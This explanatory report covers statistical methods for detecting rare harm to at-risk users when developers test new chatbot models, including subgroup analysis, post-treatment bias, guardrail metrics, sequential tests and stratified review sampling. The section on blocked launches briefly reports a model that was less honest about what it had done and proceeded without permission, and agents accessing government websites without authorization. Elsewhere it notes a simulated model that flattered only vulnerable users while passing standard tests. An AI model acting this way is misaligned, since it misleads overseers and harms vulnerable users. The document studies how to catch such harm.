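Looking at many subgroups can help engineers find faults. *False Discovery Rate Controlled Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Detection for Online Controlled Experiments* (Xie, Chen and Shi, 2018) describes a test at Snap, the maker of Snapchat, in which a decline was concentrated among the users who viewed the most snaps. Engineers looked into how the app handled large stacks of snaps and found a critical performance fault.

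Testing each extra subgroup adds another chance of a false alarm. Xie and colleagues simulated 30 subgroups in which the new version had no effect. When they tested each at the usual 5% threshold, three showed a significant effect. With 30 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 79%.

The traditional solution is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 30 subgroups, it lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0017. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but it misses many real effects. Xie and colleagues instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false. Their method for finding unusual subgroups works as follows:

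1. Convert each user's outcome into a rough measure of the effect on that user. When half of users get each model, this means doubling the outcome for those with the new version, and doubling it and reversing its sign for those with the old one. One such number is almost meaningless, but the average over a subgroup is an unbiased estimate of the subgroup effect.
2. Subtract the average effect over all users, then calculate a p-value for each subgroup. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would make the subgroup differ from the average by at least this much.
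3. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest and compare the first with q/m, the second with 2q/m, the third with 3q/m and so on, where m is the number of subgroups and q is the acceptable false discovery rate.
4. Find the last p-value in the list that is at or below its limit. Report that subgroup and all those before it.

Steps 3 and 4 are the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Suppose the smallest of 30 p-values are 0.001, 0.003, 0.0045 and 0.02, and the rest are above 0.05. With q at 5%, the first four limits are 0.0017, 0.0033, 0.005 and 0.0067, so the procedure selects three subgroups, while the Bonferroni correction would select one.

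Xie and colleagues also describe a method for finding which traits, such as age or country, matter. It creates an artificial copy of each trait, called a "knockoff", which is correlated with the other traits in the same way as the original but has no relationship of its own with the outcome. The method selects a trait only if it predicts the effect clearly better than its copy.

In one real Snap test, both methods found that a new layout had worked less well in English-speaking countries than elsewhere. The company then realized that the layout favored content in other languages and suppressed high-quality English content. The researchers had set q at 20%, accepting that on average up to a fifth of such findings might be false. In a second test, the Benjamini–Hochberg method identified one subgroup and the knockoff method identified none, probably because any real differences were too small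 to detect.

These corrections limit false alarms but make a test more likely to miss real harm, so they are a poor fit for a small group that the developer already has reason to worry about. If the candidate doubled the rate of undesired responses from 10% to 20%, a test of 70 at-risk users per group would have about 39% power at the 5% threshold. A Bonferroni correction for 30 subgroups would reduce that to about 7%. A developer can avoid this loss by naming at-risk users as a primary subgroup before the test and applying the correction only to the exploratory search. Naming them after the test, because their results look interesting, would bring the false alarms back.

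### Causal trees and forests

Sometimes a developer doesn't know which groups to check. A causal tree searches for them by repeatedly dividing users according to their traits, for example into those who mostly write at night and those who don't, then dividing each part again by age. The groups at the end are called leaves. Athey and Imbens (2015), in *Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects*, proposed growing such trees with "honest" sample splitting:

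1. Randomly divide the users in the test into two samples, each containing users of both models.
2. In the first sample, try dividing users by every available trait and cut-off. Choose the division that best separates users with different effects, allowing for the extra noise in small groups.
3. Repeat within each part, then remove divisions that don't hold up when checked on held-out portions of the first sample.
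4. Fix the groups. Ignore the effects measured in the first sample.
5. Place the users from the second sample in these groups and calculate the difference in means between the two models in each group, with a confidence interval.

Without the second sample, the estimates would be exaggerated. The tree selects groups where the effect seems extreme, so it tends to gather users whose outcomes were extreme by luck. The second sample's outcomes were not used to form the groups, so the ordinary formulas for confidence intervals apply there, as if the developer had chosen the groups in advance. Athey and Imbens acknowledge that this reduces precision, because each step uses fewer users.

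A causal forest averages many trees, each grown on a different random part of the data. Its estimates are smoother than those from a single tree, which can change a lot when a few users are added or removed. *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests* (2015) builds these forests from honest trees and obtains confidence intervals for individual combinations of traits.

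A forest is still unlikely to find a group as small as 0.07% of users. A common criterion scores each division by multiplying together the shares of users on its two sides and the squared difference between their effects. If the candidate lowered the thumbs-up share by 10 points among at-risk users and left it unchanged for everyone else, separating the at-risk users would score about as well as dividing all users into halves whose effects differed by 0.5 points. In a test with 100,000 users per group, random halves differ by at least that much about 14% of the time. If a tree could also choose among 20 irrelevant traits, there would be about a 95% chance that at least one would score as well as the real group. These figures assume that the tree uses all the data to form groups; an honest tree uses only part of it, which makes the scores even noisier.

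The calculation also assumes that a single recorded trait identifies at-risk users. A forest given only age, language and hours of use would have to identify them by combining several weak predictors. Even if it succeeded, the estimate would be imprecise, because an even honest split would leave only 70 of the test's 140 at-risk users for estimation, or 35 per model. The margin of error would grow from ±10 to ±14 points.

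Cattaneo, Klusowski and Yu (2025), in *Accuracy Limits of Causal Trees for Individualized Treatment Effects*, found that even when the true effect is the same for everyone, the standard way of growing trees often cuts off a tiny group at the edge of the data, whose estimated effect is then mostly noise. They proved that the largest error anywhere in the tree can shrink extremely slowly as the number of users grows, and that honest splitting does not solve this. A tree could therefore have a small average error over all users and still be badly wrong about the few people the developer most wants to protect. Requiring a minimum number of users per leaf reduces the noise, but if the minimum is larger than the at-risk group, any leaf that contains at-risk users will also contain others.

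A risk score built before the test may work better. The developer trains a model on older conversations to predict which users will show signs of crisis, scores every user using data from before the test, and sets a cut-off in advance. For a service of ChatGPT's size, the older data could include hundreds of thousands of at-risk users instead of 140. In the live test, the developer then checks only whether the candidate does worse among high-scoring users, so they don't need to correct for searching through many groups.

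Suppose the top 1% of scores included half of all at-risk users. Each test group of 100,000 users would have 1,000 high-scoring users, of whom about 35 would be at risk. Reviewers could examine the conversations of these 1,000 users far more closely than those of the whole group, and might find people who are heading toward a crisis but have not yet shown clear signs. However, scoring users does not increase the number of cases, and the other half of the at-risk users would be outside the high-scoring group.

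### When the model changes who is counted

A warmer candidate model may lead people to disclose suicidal thoughts that they would have kept from the current model. If the developer identifies at-risk users from what they write during the test, the at-risk groups using the two models may no longer be comparable.

In an invented example, each test group includes 1,000 people in crisis. Of these, 700 would reveal their crisis to either model, and 300 would reveal it only to the candidate model.

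| People in crisis | Undesired response from current model | Undesired response from candidate model |
|---|---|---|
| 700 who would tell either model | 70 (10%) | 84 (12%) |
| 300 who would tell only the candidate | 6 (2%), but not counted | 6 (2%) |
| All 1,000 | 76 (7.6%) | 90 (9%) |
| Those the developer counts as at risk | 70 of 700 (10%) | 90 of 1,000 (9%) |

The candidate is worse for the first 700 people and no better for the other 300, but the rate the developer measures falls from 10% to 9% because the 300 newly counted people are easier to answer well and lower its average. The error can also go the other way. If the candidate treated the first 700 exactly as the current model does, but the additional 300 who opened up to it were so ill that 20% of them received an undesired response, its measured rate would be 13%. It would then look more harmful even if it treated every person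 as well as the current model did.

Whether a user is counted depends on both the model version and the user's own condition, so analyzing only the counted users creates a link between version and condition that random assignment had removed. Statisticians call this post-treatment bias. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that such a comparison generally has no causal meaning unless each person would be classified the same way under both versions. Adding users narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value without reducing the bias.

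Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, showed how large the bias can be when subgroups are defined by answers given after the treatment. About 1,200 people recruited online read a short biography of a Colorado judge, and half were also told that Donald Trump had named her as a possible Supreme Court nominee. This endorsement lowered support for keeping her in office by 0.21 points on a four-point scale. The researchers then split participants by how close they felt to the judge's ideology, which they had been asked after reading the biography. The endorsement seemed to raise support by 0.26 points among people who felt close to her and lower it by 0.46 among the rest. Both estimates were highly significant but biased. The endorsement had made the judge seem more conservative, so the people who felt close to her after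 reading about it were more conservative than those who felt close to her without it.

The mistake is common. Montgomery and colleagues found that 35 of 75 experimental studies published in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014 selected or adjusted for something the experiment could have changed. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the monthlong study of 981 ChatGPT users mentioned earlier, may have the same weakness. It reports that among participants with high initial emotional dependence, those assigned an engaging voice ended up less dependent than those assigned text. But the researchers measured this initial dependence after a week of use, when the assigned version could already have affected it.

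A similar error reversed the result of a live test at Microsoft. The company increased the number of items in a picture carousel on its MSN website from 12 to 16, and engagement appeared to fall. According to Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing*, some people had used the new version so heavily that software wrongly classified them as bots and removed them from the analysis. The corrected analysis showed that engagement had risen.

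### Do people disclose more to some chatbots?

Some evidence suggests that a chatbot's design affects how much people reveal, though not always in the expected direction. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. Participants revealed more personal information and thoughts to the engaging voice than to the neutral one, but not more feelings. They revealed most in text, perhaps because typing is more private than speaking.

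In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. The number of personal disclosures rose over time in every group, and it rose faster when the chatbot remembered earlier sessions. The average count over the study was 3.34 with memory and 3.04 without personalization, a difference that narrowly missed significance after correction. Participants' own reports of how much they had revealed did not differ between the two versions, so a developer relying on a questionnaire would have missed any change.

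Neither experiment selected people in crisis, so the size of the effect on disclosures of suicidal intent is unknown. Even a small effect could matter, because a developer may be looking for a difference of only a few percentage points between models.

### Ways to avoid the bias

The safest approach is to classify users only by conversations from before the test. The candidate model can't have influenced those conversations, so both groups contain the same kinds of people on average. Montgomery and colleagues recommend measuring any trait used to define subgroups before an experiment starts. Using stored conversations also avoids a problem with surveys. Blackwell and colleagues show that asking people about a sensitive subject beforehand can change how they respond to whatever follows.

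This method excludes people without a history. New users have no earlier conversations, and some established users will be having their first crisis, as most of the 28 patients in the Vanderbilt study were. If only 60% of the 70 at-risk users in each group had shown earlier signs, 42 would remain and the margin of error would grow from ±10 to about ±13 points. The result would also apply only to people with a known history.

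For new users, the developer can classify the first message each person sends in the test, before either model has replied. This follows Microsoft's rule that users must be selected only by what happened before they encountered the change. Only the first message of the whole test can be used, because by the second conversation the model may already have affected what the person writes. This method will also miss people who open with a question about homework and mention suicide an hour later.

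Another option is to count undesired responses among all users assigned to each model, without selecting a subgroup. For an outcome that only at-risk users can have, this reduces precision only slightly. In the previous section's example, it required 1.1 million users per group instead of 970,000. In the table above, it would have correctly shown an increase, from 70 recorded cases for the current model to 90 for the candidate. But it would have overstated that increase, which was actually from 76 to 90, because the classifier never examined the six undesired responses to people who had hidden their crisis from the current model. For thumbs-up ratings, which any user can give, averaging over everyone would again hide the effect.

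Statisticians have also used principal stratification to try to estimate the effect among people who would be counted whichever version they used. *Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials* applies this method to a trial of remote care for older people, where outcomes other than death can be compared properly only among those who would survive with or without the care. The researchers assume that remote care never causes a death. The equivalent assumption here is that the warmer model never makes anyone hide a crisis they would have revealed to the current one.

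Even if that is true, the answer may be too vague to use. In the example, 700 of the 1,000 people counted with the candidate would have told either model, but the developer can't tell which 700. They could have received any number of the 90 undesired responses, so the candidate's rate among them could be anywhere from 0% to 12.9%, compared with 10% for the current model. Narrowing that range requires further assumptions that nobody can test, as *Using the ICH estimand framework to improve the interpretation of treatment effects* points out for trials of online therapy.

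Whatever method it uses, the developer should compare how many users it classifies as at risk with each model. Microsoft runs a check of this kind on user counts before it shows anyone the results of a live test, and flags a mismatch if chance would produce one that large less than once in 2,000 tests. This check would easily flag counts of 700 and 1,000. In a test with 70 people in crisis per group, the same ratio would give counts of about 49 and 70. The check would not flag these, because chance alone would produce such a mismatch about one time in twenty. Equal counts don't rule out bias either, since the two models may prompt different people to reveal signs of risk. Montgomery and colleagues therefore advise against relying on such checks to rule out bias, and recommend designing the test so that it can't arise.

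## How do guardrail metrics and stopping rules work when harm is rare?

To decide whether to release a candidate model, a developer needs a rule for acting on an uncertain estimate of its effect on at-risk users, even if that estimate is unbiased. Many companies use guardrail metrics, which must not worsen beyond a set limit, whatever the gains elsewhere. A guardrail on undesired responses would stop a developer from accepting more of them in exchange for higher average satisfaction. How well it protects at-risk users depends on the criteria for passing it.

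### "No significant worsening" does not mean safe

A deterioration test starts from the assumption that the candidate is no worse than the current model, and it flags a problem only if the data are strong enough evidence against that. Suppose a test has 100,000 users per group, and the candidate gives an undesired response to 15% of at-risk users instead of the illustrative 10%. A one-sided test at the 5% level would detect the difference only about a fifth of the time. The rest of the time, the developer could truthfully report "no significant worsening" for a model that gives at-risk users 50% more undesired responses. A smaller test would miss the difference even more often.

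A non-inferiority test starts from the opposite assumption, that the candidate is worse by at least a set amount, called the non-inferiority margin. The candidate passes only if the upper confidence limit for the worsening is below the margin. A test with too few users has a wide confidence interval, so the candidate will usually fail.

Suppose the developer wants to rule out a 20% relative rise, from 7 to 8.4 undesired responses per 100,000 users. If the two models are in fact equally safe, the number of users needed in each group is:

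n per group = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / margin² = 6.18 × 0.00014 / 0.000014² ≈ 4.4 million

Here p is the current rate, 1.645 corresponds to a one-sided 5% level, and 0.84 to 80% power. The two groups together would include about 1.1% of 800 million weekly users.

The developer would expect about 309 undesired responses in each group. If the current model gave exactly that many, the candidate would pass with up to about 330 and be significantly worse with more than about 350. Between those numbers, the developer could establish neither harm nor safety.

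With 100,000 users per group, the current model would be expected to give 7 undesired responses, and the candidate would have to give 3 or fewer to pass. An equally safe candidate would pass only about 8% of the time. OpenAI has recently said that it observed no increase in undesired responses in live tests, but this does not establish non-inferiority because the company published no margin or confidence interval.

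### Spotify's rules for combining metrics

A release decision usually involves several metrics. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes the rule used at the music service Spotify. The rule recommends releasing a change only if all four conditions in the table hold.

| Type of metric | Condition for release | Example |
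|---|---|---|
| Success | At least one is significantly better | Minutes of music played |
| Guardrail | All pass a non-inferiority test | Minutes of podcasts played |
| Deterioration | None is significantly worse | Share of users with a crash |
| Quality | No check finds a fault in the test itself | Number of users in each group |

Spotify also tests its success and guardrail metrics for deterioration, partly because a careless experimenter might choose too wide a margin. In a large test, a metric can be significantly worse and still be within such a margin.

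Each extra success metric raises the chance that a useless change will look good, so Spotify applies the Bonferroni correction to those metrics. Guardrails don't need the correction because all of them must pass, so adding one can't make it easier to release a harmful change.

Extra guardrails make it harder to release a good change. If a test has ten independent guardrails with 80% power each, a change that affects none of them will pass all ten only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). Schultzberg and colleagues therefore divide the acceptable risk of rejecting a good change by the number of guardrails plus one. A chatbot developer with three guardrails, for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, would divide a 20% risk by four, which leaves 5% for each guardrail and so requires 95% power for each. If the harm each guardrail measures were as rare as in the worked example, this would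 raise the requirement from 4.4 million users per group to 7.7 million. Allowing for false alarms from the deterioration and quality checks would raise it to about 8.3 million.

In a simulation with five success metrics and five guardrails, all independent, the rule approved a truly good change 26% of the time without the adjustment and 86% of the time with it.

In the Spotify example, the metric closest to harm, the share of users with a crash, gets only a deterioration test. Schultzberg and colleagues acknowledge that passing such a test is not evidence of safety. They use it because it doesn't require experimenters to choose a margin, and a company that wants a higher standard can turn any deterioration metric into a guardrail. They also report that experimenters hesitate to include guardrails that need very large samples. A guardrail on undesired responses to at-risk users is an extreme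 case. If decision makers consider such a metric informally anyway, leaving it out of the decision rule only means that nobody has calculated the risk of a wrong decision.

### Protecting a chosen group

Kim, Byun and Jang (2026) apply guardrails to particular groups in *Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference*. They consider a ride-hailing company that pays drivers to work in certain parts of a city. The payments may draw drivers away from neighboring areas, so the plan that produces the most trips overall could leave people in underserved areas waiting even longer.

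The method sets a limit on how many trips the underserved areas may lose. For each plan, it calculates a pessimistic estimate of the effect on those areas, allowing for chance and bias. It then chooses the plan with the largest overall gain among those within the limit, or keeps the current arrangement if none qualifies. The researchers tested the method in a simulation based on 3.1 million trips in New York City. In a scenario where only underserved areas lost drivers to their neighbors, 0.06% of the plans it chose broke the limit, compared with 16% for a rule that used the estimates without allowing for error. The method also kept the current arrangement in about a quarter of the simulations.

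These results don't show how well a chatbot guardrail would work. The company knows which areas are underserved and can observe the same areas in many half-hour slots over six months, and trips are common. But a chatbot developer has to identify at-risk users with an imperfect classifier and sees few undesired responses. Much of the method also deals with how areas affect each other, while one person's chatbot use usually has little effect on other users.

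The problem of choosing among several options still applies here. If a developer tests ten candidates that are all exactly at the margin, with independent results, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass by luck. This is a realistic concern, since OpenAI tried several versions of the GPT-4o update it later withdrew. Kim and colleagues handle this with confidence limits that hold for all the options at once.

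### Choosing the margin and the error rates

Statistics can't determine how much extra harm is acceptable. The table shows the number of users needed for different margins, at the same 5% level and 80% power. The last column shows how many more people would receive an undesired response each week if the candidate were exactly at the margin and all 560,000 at-risk users used it.

| Margin (relative rise) | Users needed per group | Additional people affected each week |
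|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17.7 million | 5,600 |
| 20% | 4.4 million | 11,200 |
| 50% | 710,000 | 28,000 |
| 100% | 180,000 | 56,000 |

A developer could make its test small enough to run by choosing a margin of 100%, but it would then be accepting a possible doubling of undesired responses. It is better to choose the margin before calculating the sample size, and to write down how many people the margin represents.

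A margin that sounds strict can also be too loose to catch rare harm. Suppose the developer allows the share of all users who receive an undesired response to rise by no more than 0.1 percentage points. Even if the candidate failed every at-risk user, that share would rise only from 0.007% to 0.07%, which is within the margin.

Small increases in undesired responses can also accumulate across releases. In the test with 4.4 million users per group, a candidate that gives 10% more undesired responses would pass about a third of the time. Five such releases in a row would raise the rate by 61%. Comparing each candidate with a fixed older model, as well as with the current one, would help reveal the cumulative increase.

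The developer also has to decide which mistake is worse. In a non-inferiority test, the 5% level is the risk of approving a model that is exactly at the margin, and the power is the chance of approving one that is as safe as the current model. Reducing the risk of approving a model at the margin to 1% would require 7.2 million users per group. If the developer accepted rejecting half of all candidates that are as safe as the current model, it would need only 1.9 million per group at the 5% level.

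For a deterioration test in a small trial, the usual 5% false alarm level is hard to justify. With 100,000 users per group, it leaves roughly a 79% chance of missing the rise from 10% to 15%. Accepting false alarms 30% of the time would reduce that chance to about 38%. This may be sensible if an alarm leads to a review instead of an automatic rejection. With only seven to ten undesired responses in each group, clinicians could read them all in a day or two.

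### Substitute signals

Another option is to monitor something more common that should change along with the harm, such as how often the model agrees with a user's mistaken belief in any conversation. If 5% of users received such a reply in a week, ruling out a rise to 6% would take about 5,900 users per group instead of 4.4 million. A developer could also track how often the model fails to mention sources of help when a user is upset, or how often it claims to have feelings for the user.

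The substitute and the harm may not move together. A candidate model might flatter people less in everyday conversations but still go along with an elaborate delusion after 200 messages. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-5.1 Instant moved in opposite directions for emotional reliance and mental health, though both results had low confidence. Training a model to do well on the substitute may also improve the measure without helping at-risk users. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, a model that had learned to encourage only vulnerable users looked normal on standard tests of sycophancy.

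A developer could check a substitute metric against past releases by comparing its changes in live tests with changes in undesired responses measured later among far more users. But each release provides only one comparison, and the relationship may not hold for a new training method. A clear worsening in a substitute can therefore be a reason to stop a release, but a good result shouldn't replace evidence about the harm itself.

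### Checking a test while it runs

If a candidate model is harming people, the developer should find out before the planned end of the test. But ordinary confidence intervals and significance tests assume a single analysis at a time fixed in advance. If a developer compares two identical models at ten evenly spaced times and stops at the first significant difference, the false alarm rate rises from 5% to about 19%. With unlimited users and checks, a false alarm is eventually certain.

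A developer who repeatedly tests for deterioration will abandon too many good candidates. Repeated non-inferiority tests are more dangerous, because the developer can keep checking until a harmful candidate happens to pass. For a candidate exactly at the non-inferiority margin, the chance of approval would rise from 5% with one check to about 17% with ten.

Sequential tests correct for repeated checks by requiring stronger evidence at each one. In a group sequential test, the developer plans the number of checks in advance. With ten checks, using the same significance threshold of about 1.1% at each keeps the overall false alarm rate at 5%.

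Other methods allow any number of checks. A simple one considers undesired responses as they arrive, counting each affected user once. If the groups are the same size and the models are equally safe, the next undesired response is equally likely to come from either model. If the candidate gives 50% more of them, it will account for 60%. The developer can keep a score:

1. Start at 1.
2. Multiply the score by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 for each undesired response from the candidate, and by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for each one from the current model.
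3. Stop the test if the score reaches 20.

If the models are equally safe, the score is as likely to rise by 20% as to fall by 20%, so its expected value stays at 1. Because the score also can't be negative, it has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever reaching 20. The false alarm rate is therefore at most 5%, even if the developer checks after every response. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) develops more general tests, which engineers can use to compare counts of events such as errors when they test new software.

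If the candidate really gives 50% more undesired responses, the score reaches 20 after about 150 of them on average, or roughly 860,000 users per group. If it gives three times as many, about 40 undesired responses and 140,000 users per group are enough. The developer can therefore stop the most harmful candidates soonest, without knowing in advance how harmful they are.

Software companies already work this way. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) describes canary tests at companies such as Netflix, in which a tiny random share of users gets a new version first. If it produces more errors than the old version, engineers halt the release and restore the old one. Developers also need these tests to end, so *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) adds a rule for stopping once they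 can conclude that any difference between the versions is small, which caps the sample size.

It is reasonable to check for harm continuously but test for safety only once, at the planned end. Schultzberg and colleagues simulated this with 100 interim checks for deterioration. The checks detected about 73% of changes that worsened a guardrail by the full margin. They hardly affected the final non-inferiority test, which harmless changes passed 79% of the time instead of 80%.

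Crashes happen quickly, but a delusion may take weeks to develop in conversation with a chatbot. A candidate model could look safer at first because it avoids clumsy replies, then do worse as conversations grow longer. In *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry*, Lindon and Kallus (2026) developed confidence intervals that remain valid at every check, even when outcomes are delayed. The intervals cover only the difference that has appeared so far, and which version is better may depend on how long one waits. They suggest that in many cases experimenters should continue until they have observed everyone for a period fixed in advance. A chatbot developer could stop early for harm but would have to wait until then to conclude that the candidate is safe.

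### Staged rollouts

In a staged rollout, the developer gives the candidate to more people only after it passes the current stage. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) combines this approach with sequential testing. The table shows how this might work for the shared example. The last column assumes that the candidate gives an undesired response to 15% of at-risk users instead of 10%.

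| Users per group | At-risk users given the candidate | What the developer can usually do | Additional people affected in a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 | Detect a tripling of undesired responses | About 4 |
| 1 million | 700 | Detect a 50% rise | 35 |
| 4.4 million | About 3,100 | Rule out a 20% rise if the models are equally safe | About 155 |
| Full release (800 million users) | 560,000 | Monitor without a control group | 28,000 |

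The first stage can't show that the candidate is safe, but it can prevent a disaster in the second. By the end of the second stage, the developer would probably have detected the 50% rise, after about 40 extra people had received an undesired response. A full release without these stages would have affected 28,000 people in the first week.

Combining data from different stages can make equally safe models appear to differ. Suppose 1% of users have the candidate in the first week and 50% in the second. The models are equally safe, but distressing news doubles the rate of undesired responses for both in the second week, from 7 to 14 per 100,000. Over both weeks, the candidate's rate would be 13.9 and the current model's 9.3, because most of the candidate's data come from the worse week. Comparing the models within each week, or using equal groups at every stage, avoids this error.

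A chatbot with one million weekly users can't reach even the second stage in a week. Its developer can use a staged rollout to catch very large increases in harm, but would need other evidence to rule out moderate ones.

### OpenAI's commitment to block launches

Guardrails protect users only if the developer is willing to act on them. In May 2025, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even if live tests looked good. It said it would rely on proxy measurements or testers' impressions if necessary. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early. Volunteers may notice faults that staff have missed, but they are not a random sample, so their feedback can't show how often a fault harms at-risk users.

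In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health to its baseline safety evaluations. But it released GPT-5.1 and the August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 Sol even though both had done worse than their predecessors in some offline evaluations. These decisions may have been reasonable, but neither is an example of concern about a model's behavior overriding good results from a live test.

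The clearest example of a blocked launch came in September 2026, when OpenAI called off the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to continue with a task without asking permission (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

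Deception was on OpenAI's 2025 list, so the decision is good evidence that a behavior problem can stop a release, but weaker evidence about the protection of at-risk users. Researchers found the problems in internal testing, and the week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after its agents accessed government websites without authorization. An earlier pause in work on Astra, which Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported in August, was over cybersecurity.

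There appears to be no public case of OpenAI blocking a model over harm to people in crisis when users had liked it in a live test. Such a case could have gone unreported, since a company doesn't have to announce that it rejected one of several candidates. If a company published its guardrails, margins and stopping rules before a test, outsiders could check whether it had followed them.

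## How does oversampling make rare conversations measurable?

A developer that samples users or conversations at random spends nearly all its effort on people who are not at risk. Oversampling means making rare cases a larger share of what is examined than they are of traffic. A developer can have people read more of the conversations that a classifier flags as suspicious, which saves reviewers' time but adds no at-risk users to the test. It can also add cases by enrolling more at-risk users. Both methods produce an unrepresentative sample, so a developer that wants a rate for all users has to correct for how it selected the sample.

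### Weighting a lopsided sample

In an invented example, a classifier flags 2,000 of a million conversations, and the user is at risk in 600 (30%) of those. The classifier misses another 100 cases among the other 998,000 conversations, so the prevalence is 700 in a million, or 0.07%. The developer knows how many conversations were flagged but not how many in either group involve a user at risk, and it can have people review only 2,000 conversations.

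A random sample of 2,000 conversations would contain 1.4 true cases on average, and about one such sample in four would contain none. The standard error of the estimated prevalence would be 0.059 percentage points, almost as large as the prevalence.

Stratified sampling divides the conversations into groups, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged conversations. They would find about 300 cases, or 15% of what they read, which is more than 200 times the true prevalence. To undo this distortion, the developer divides each label by the conversation's probability of selection, a method known as inverse-probability weighting:

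estimated prevalence = (1/N) × sum of (label / probability of selection)

N is the total number of conversations, and the label is 1 for a true case and 0 for anything else. Reviewers read one in two flagged conversations, so each one they read counts as 2. They read one in 998 of the rest, so each of those counts as 998.

The 300 flagged cases therefore stand for 600. In about nine samples out of ten, the unflagged half contains no cases, and the estimate is close to 0.06%. In the remaining samples, it contains one case, which adds 998 to the count and raises the estimate to about 0.16%. The average over many samples is the correct 0.07%, with a standard error of 0.032 percentage points.

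### Why most reviews should go to unflagged conversations

In the even split, 99% of the variance comes from the unflagged conversations, because finding one missed case changes the estimate as much as finding 499 flagged ones. Moving reviews from the flagged to the unflagged group therefore makes the estimate more precise. The best division is called Neyman allocation, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman:

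reviews in a stratum = total reviews × W × S / (sum of W × S over all strata)

W is the stratum's share of all conversations, and S is the standard deviation of its labels, √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of true cases in the stratum. For the flagged conversations, W × S is 0.002 × 0.458, or about 0.0009. For the others, it is 0.998 × 0.010, or about 0.0100. The number of reviews in each stratum should be proportional to W × S, so about 92% of the reviews should go to conversations that the classifier did not flag.

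| Division of 2,000 reviews | Flagged | Unflagged | True cases expected | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 4 | 1,996 | 1.4 | 0.059 |
| Even split | 1,000 | 1,000 | 300 | 0.032 |
| Neyman allocation | 168 | 1,832 | 51 | 0.024 |

Neyman allocation finds far fewer cases than the even split but estimates the prevalence better. It still has only a 17% chance of finding even one missed case. If a developer finds none, the million conversations could still contain about 1,600 missed cases by the rule of three. Its software would also understate the standard error, because the usual formula would give about 0.007 points, less than a third of the true value.

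The developer could estimate the prevalence more precisely, to within a fifth of its value, by reading all 2,000 flagged conversations and about 20,000 others. A purely random sample would need about 137,000 conversations for the same precision.

Better strata can make the estimate much more precise without additional reviews. Suppose the classifier can also pick out 20,000 borderline conversations that contain 80 of the 100 missed cases. Making these a third stratum would give a standard error of 0.015 points with the same 2,000 reviews.

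Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, tested stratified sampling on a similar problem, estimating how many violations a platform's automated moderation misses. They used 1.7 million comments from news sites and a filter that removed comments containing certain keywords. The filter classified 95% of comments correctly but caught only a third of the toxic ones. Using a good classifier to form the strata cut the number of human labels needed to estimate how common toxic comments were among those that remained by up to half, compared with random sampling. A poor classifier makes the strata less useful, but it does not bias the estimate, because people make the final judgment in every stratum.

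Neyman allocation requires the share of cases in each stratum, which is what the developer is trying to find out. Wei and colleagues recommend first reviewing a small pilot sample from each stratum. When cases are very rare, the pilot will usually find none among the unflagged conversations, and Neyman allocation would then assign no further reviews to them. To avoid this, they add one imaginary positive and one imaginary negative to each stratum's pilot results. In the two-stratum example, a pilot of 200 unflagged conversations with no cases would then lead the developer to put almost 99% of its reviews in the unflagged stratum. That is more than the ideal share, but the standard error would be 0.029 points, still slightly lower than with the even split.

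### Comparing two models requires a different division

A developer may care less about how common crises are than about whether a candidate model handles them worse. Reviewing unflagged conversations is then a poor use of reviewers' time, because only about one in 10,000 contains a case that could reveal a difference.

Suppose each model has had a million conversations like those in the example, each with a different user, and the developer can review 2,000 per model. The current model gives an undesired response in the illustrative 10% of true cases and the candidate in 15%. If reviewers read only flagged conversations, they would have 600 true cases per model and about 75% power to detect the rise. If they used the Neyman allocation for prevalence, they would have about 51 true cases per model and 12% power. The best allocation for estimating prevalence is close to the worst for comparing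 the models' responses, and vice versa, so a developer who wants to do both should set aside separate reviews for each.

A comparison of flagged conversations applies only to the kind of case the classifier can find. The classifier should use only what each user wrote before receiving a reply, to avoid post-treatment bias.

### Unequal sampling on online platforms

Social media companies have used unequal sampling for years to estimate how often people see content that breaks the rules. Facebook (2019) explained that it samples views of posts, so a post with a million views is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post with one. A chatbot developer that draws messages at random also oversamples people who write a lot, perhaps without intending to. To estimate the share of users affected, it would have to give less weight to each message from a heavy user.

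YouTube combines sampling by views with stratification. Barnett (2021) reviewed its methods in *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology*, a review that Google requested and paid for. A classifier gives each video a risk score, and YouTube divides views into four strata by score, plus a fifth for videos that have no score yet. People review thousands of sampled views a day. Each day, YouTube revises how it divides the sample among the strata, based on the violation rates in each stratum over the previous 90 days. Barnett suggested considering a shorter period, since a 90-day average might reflect a sudden change too slowly.

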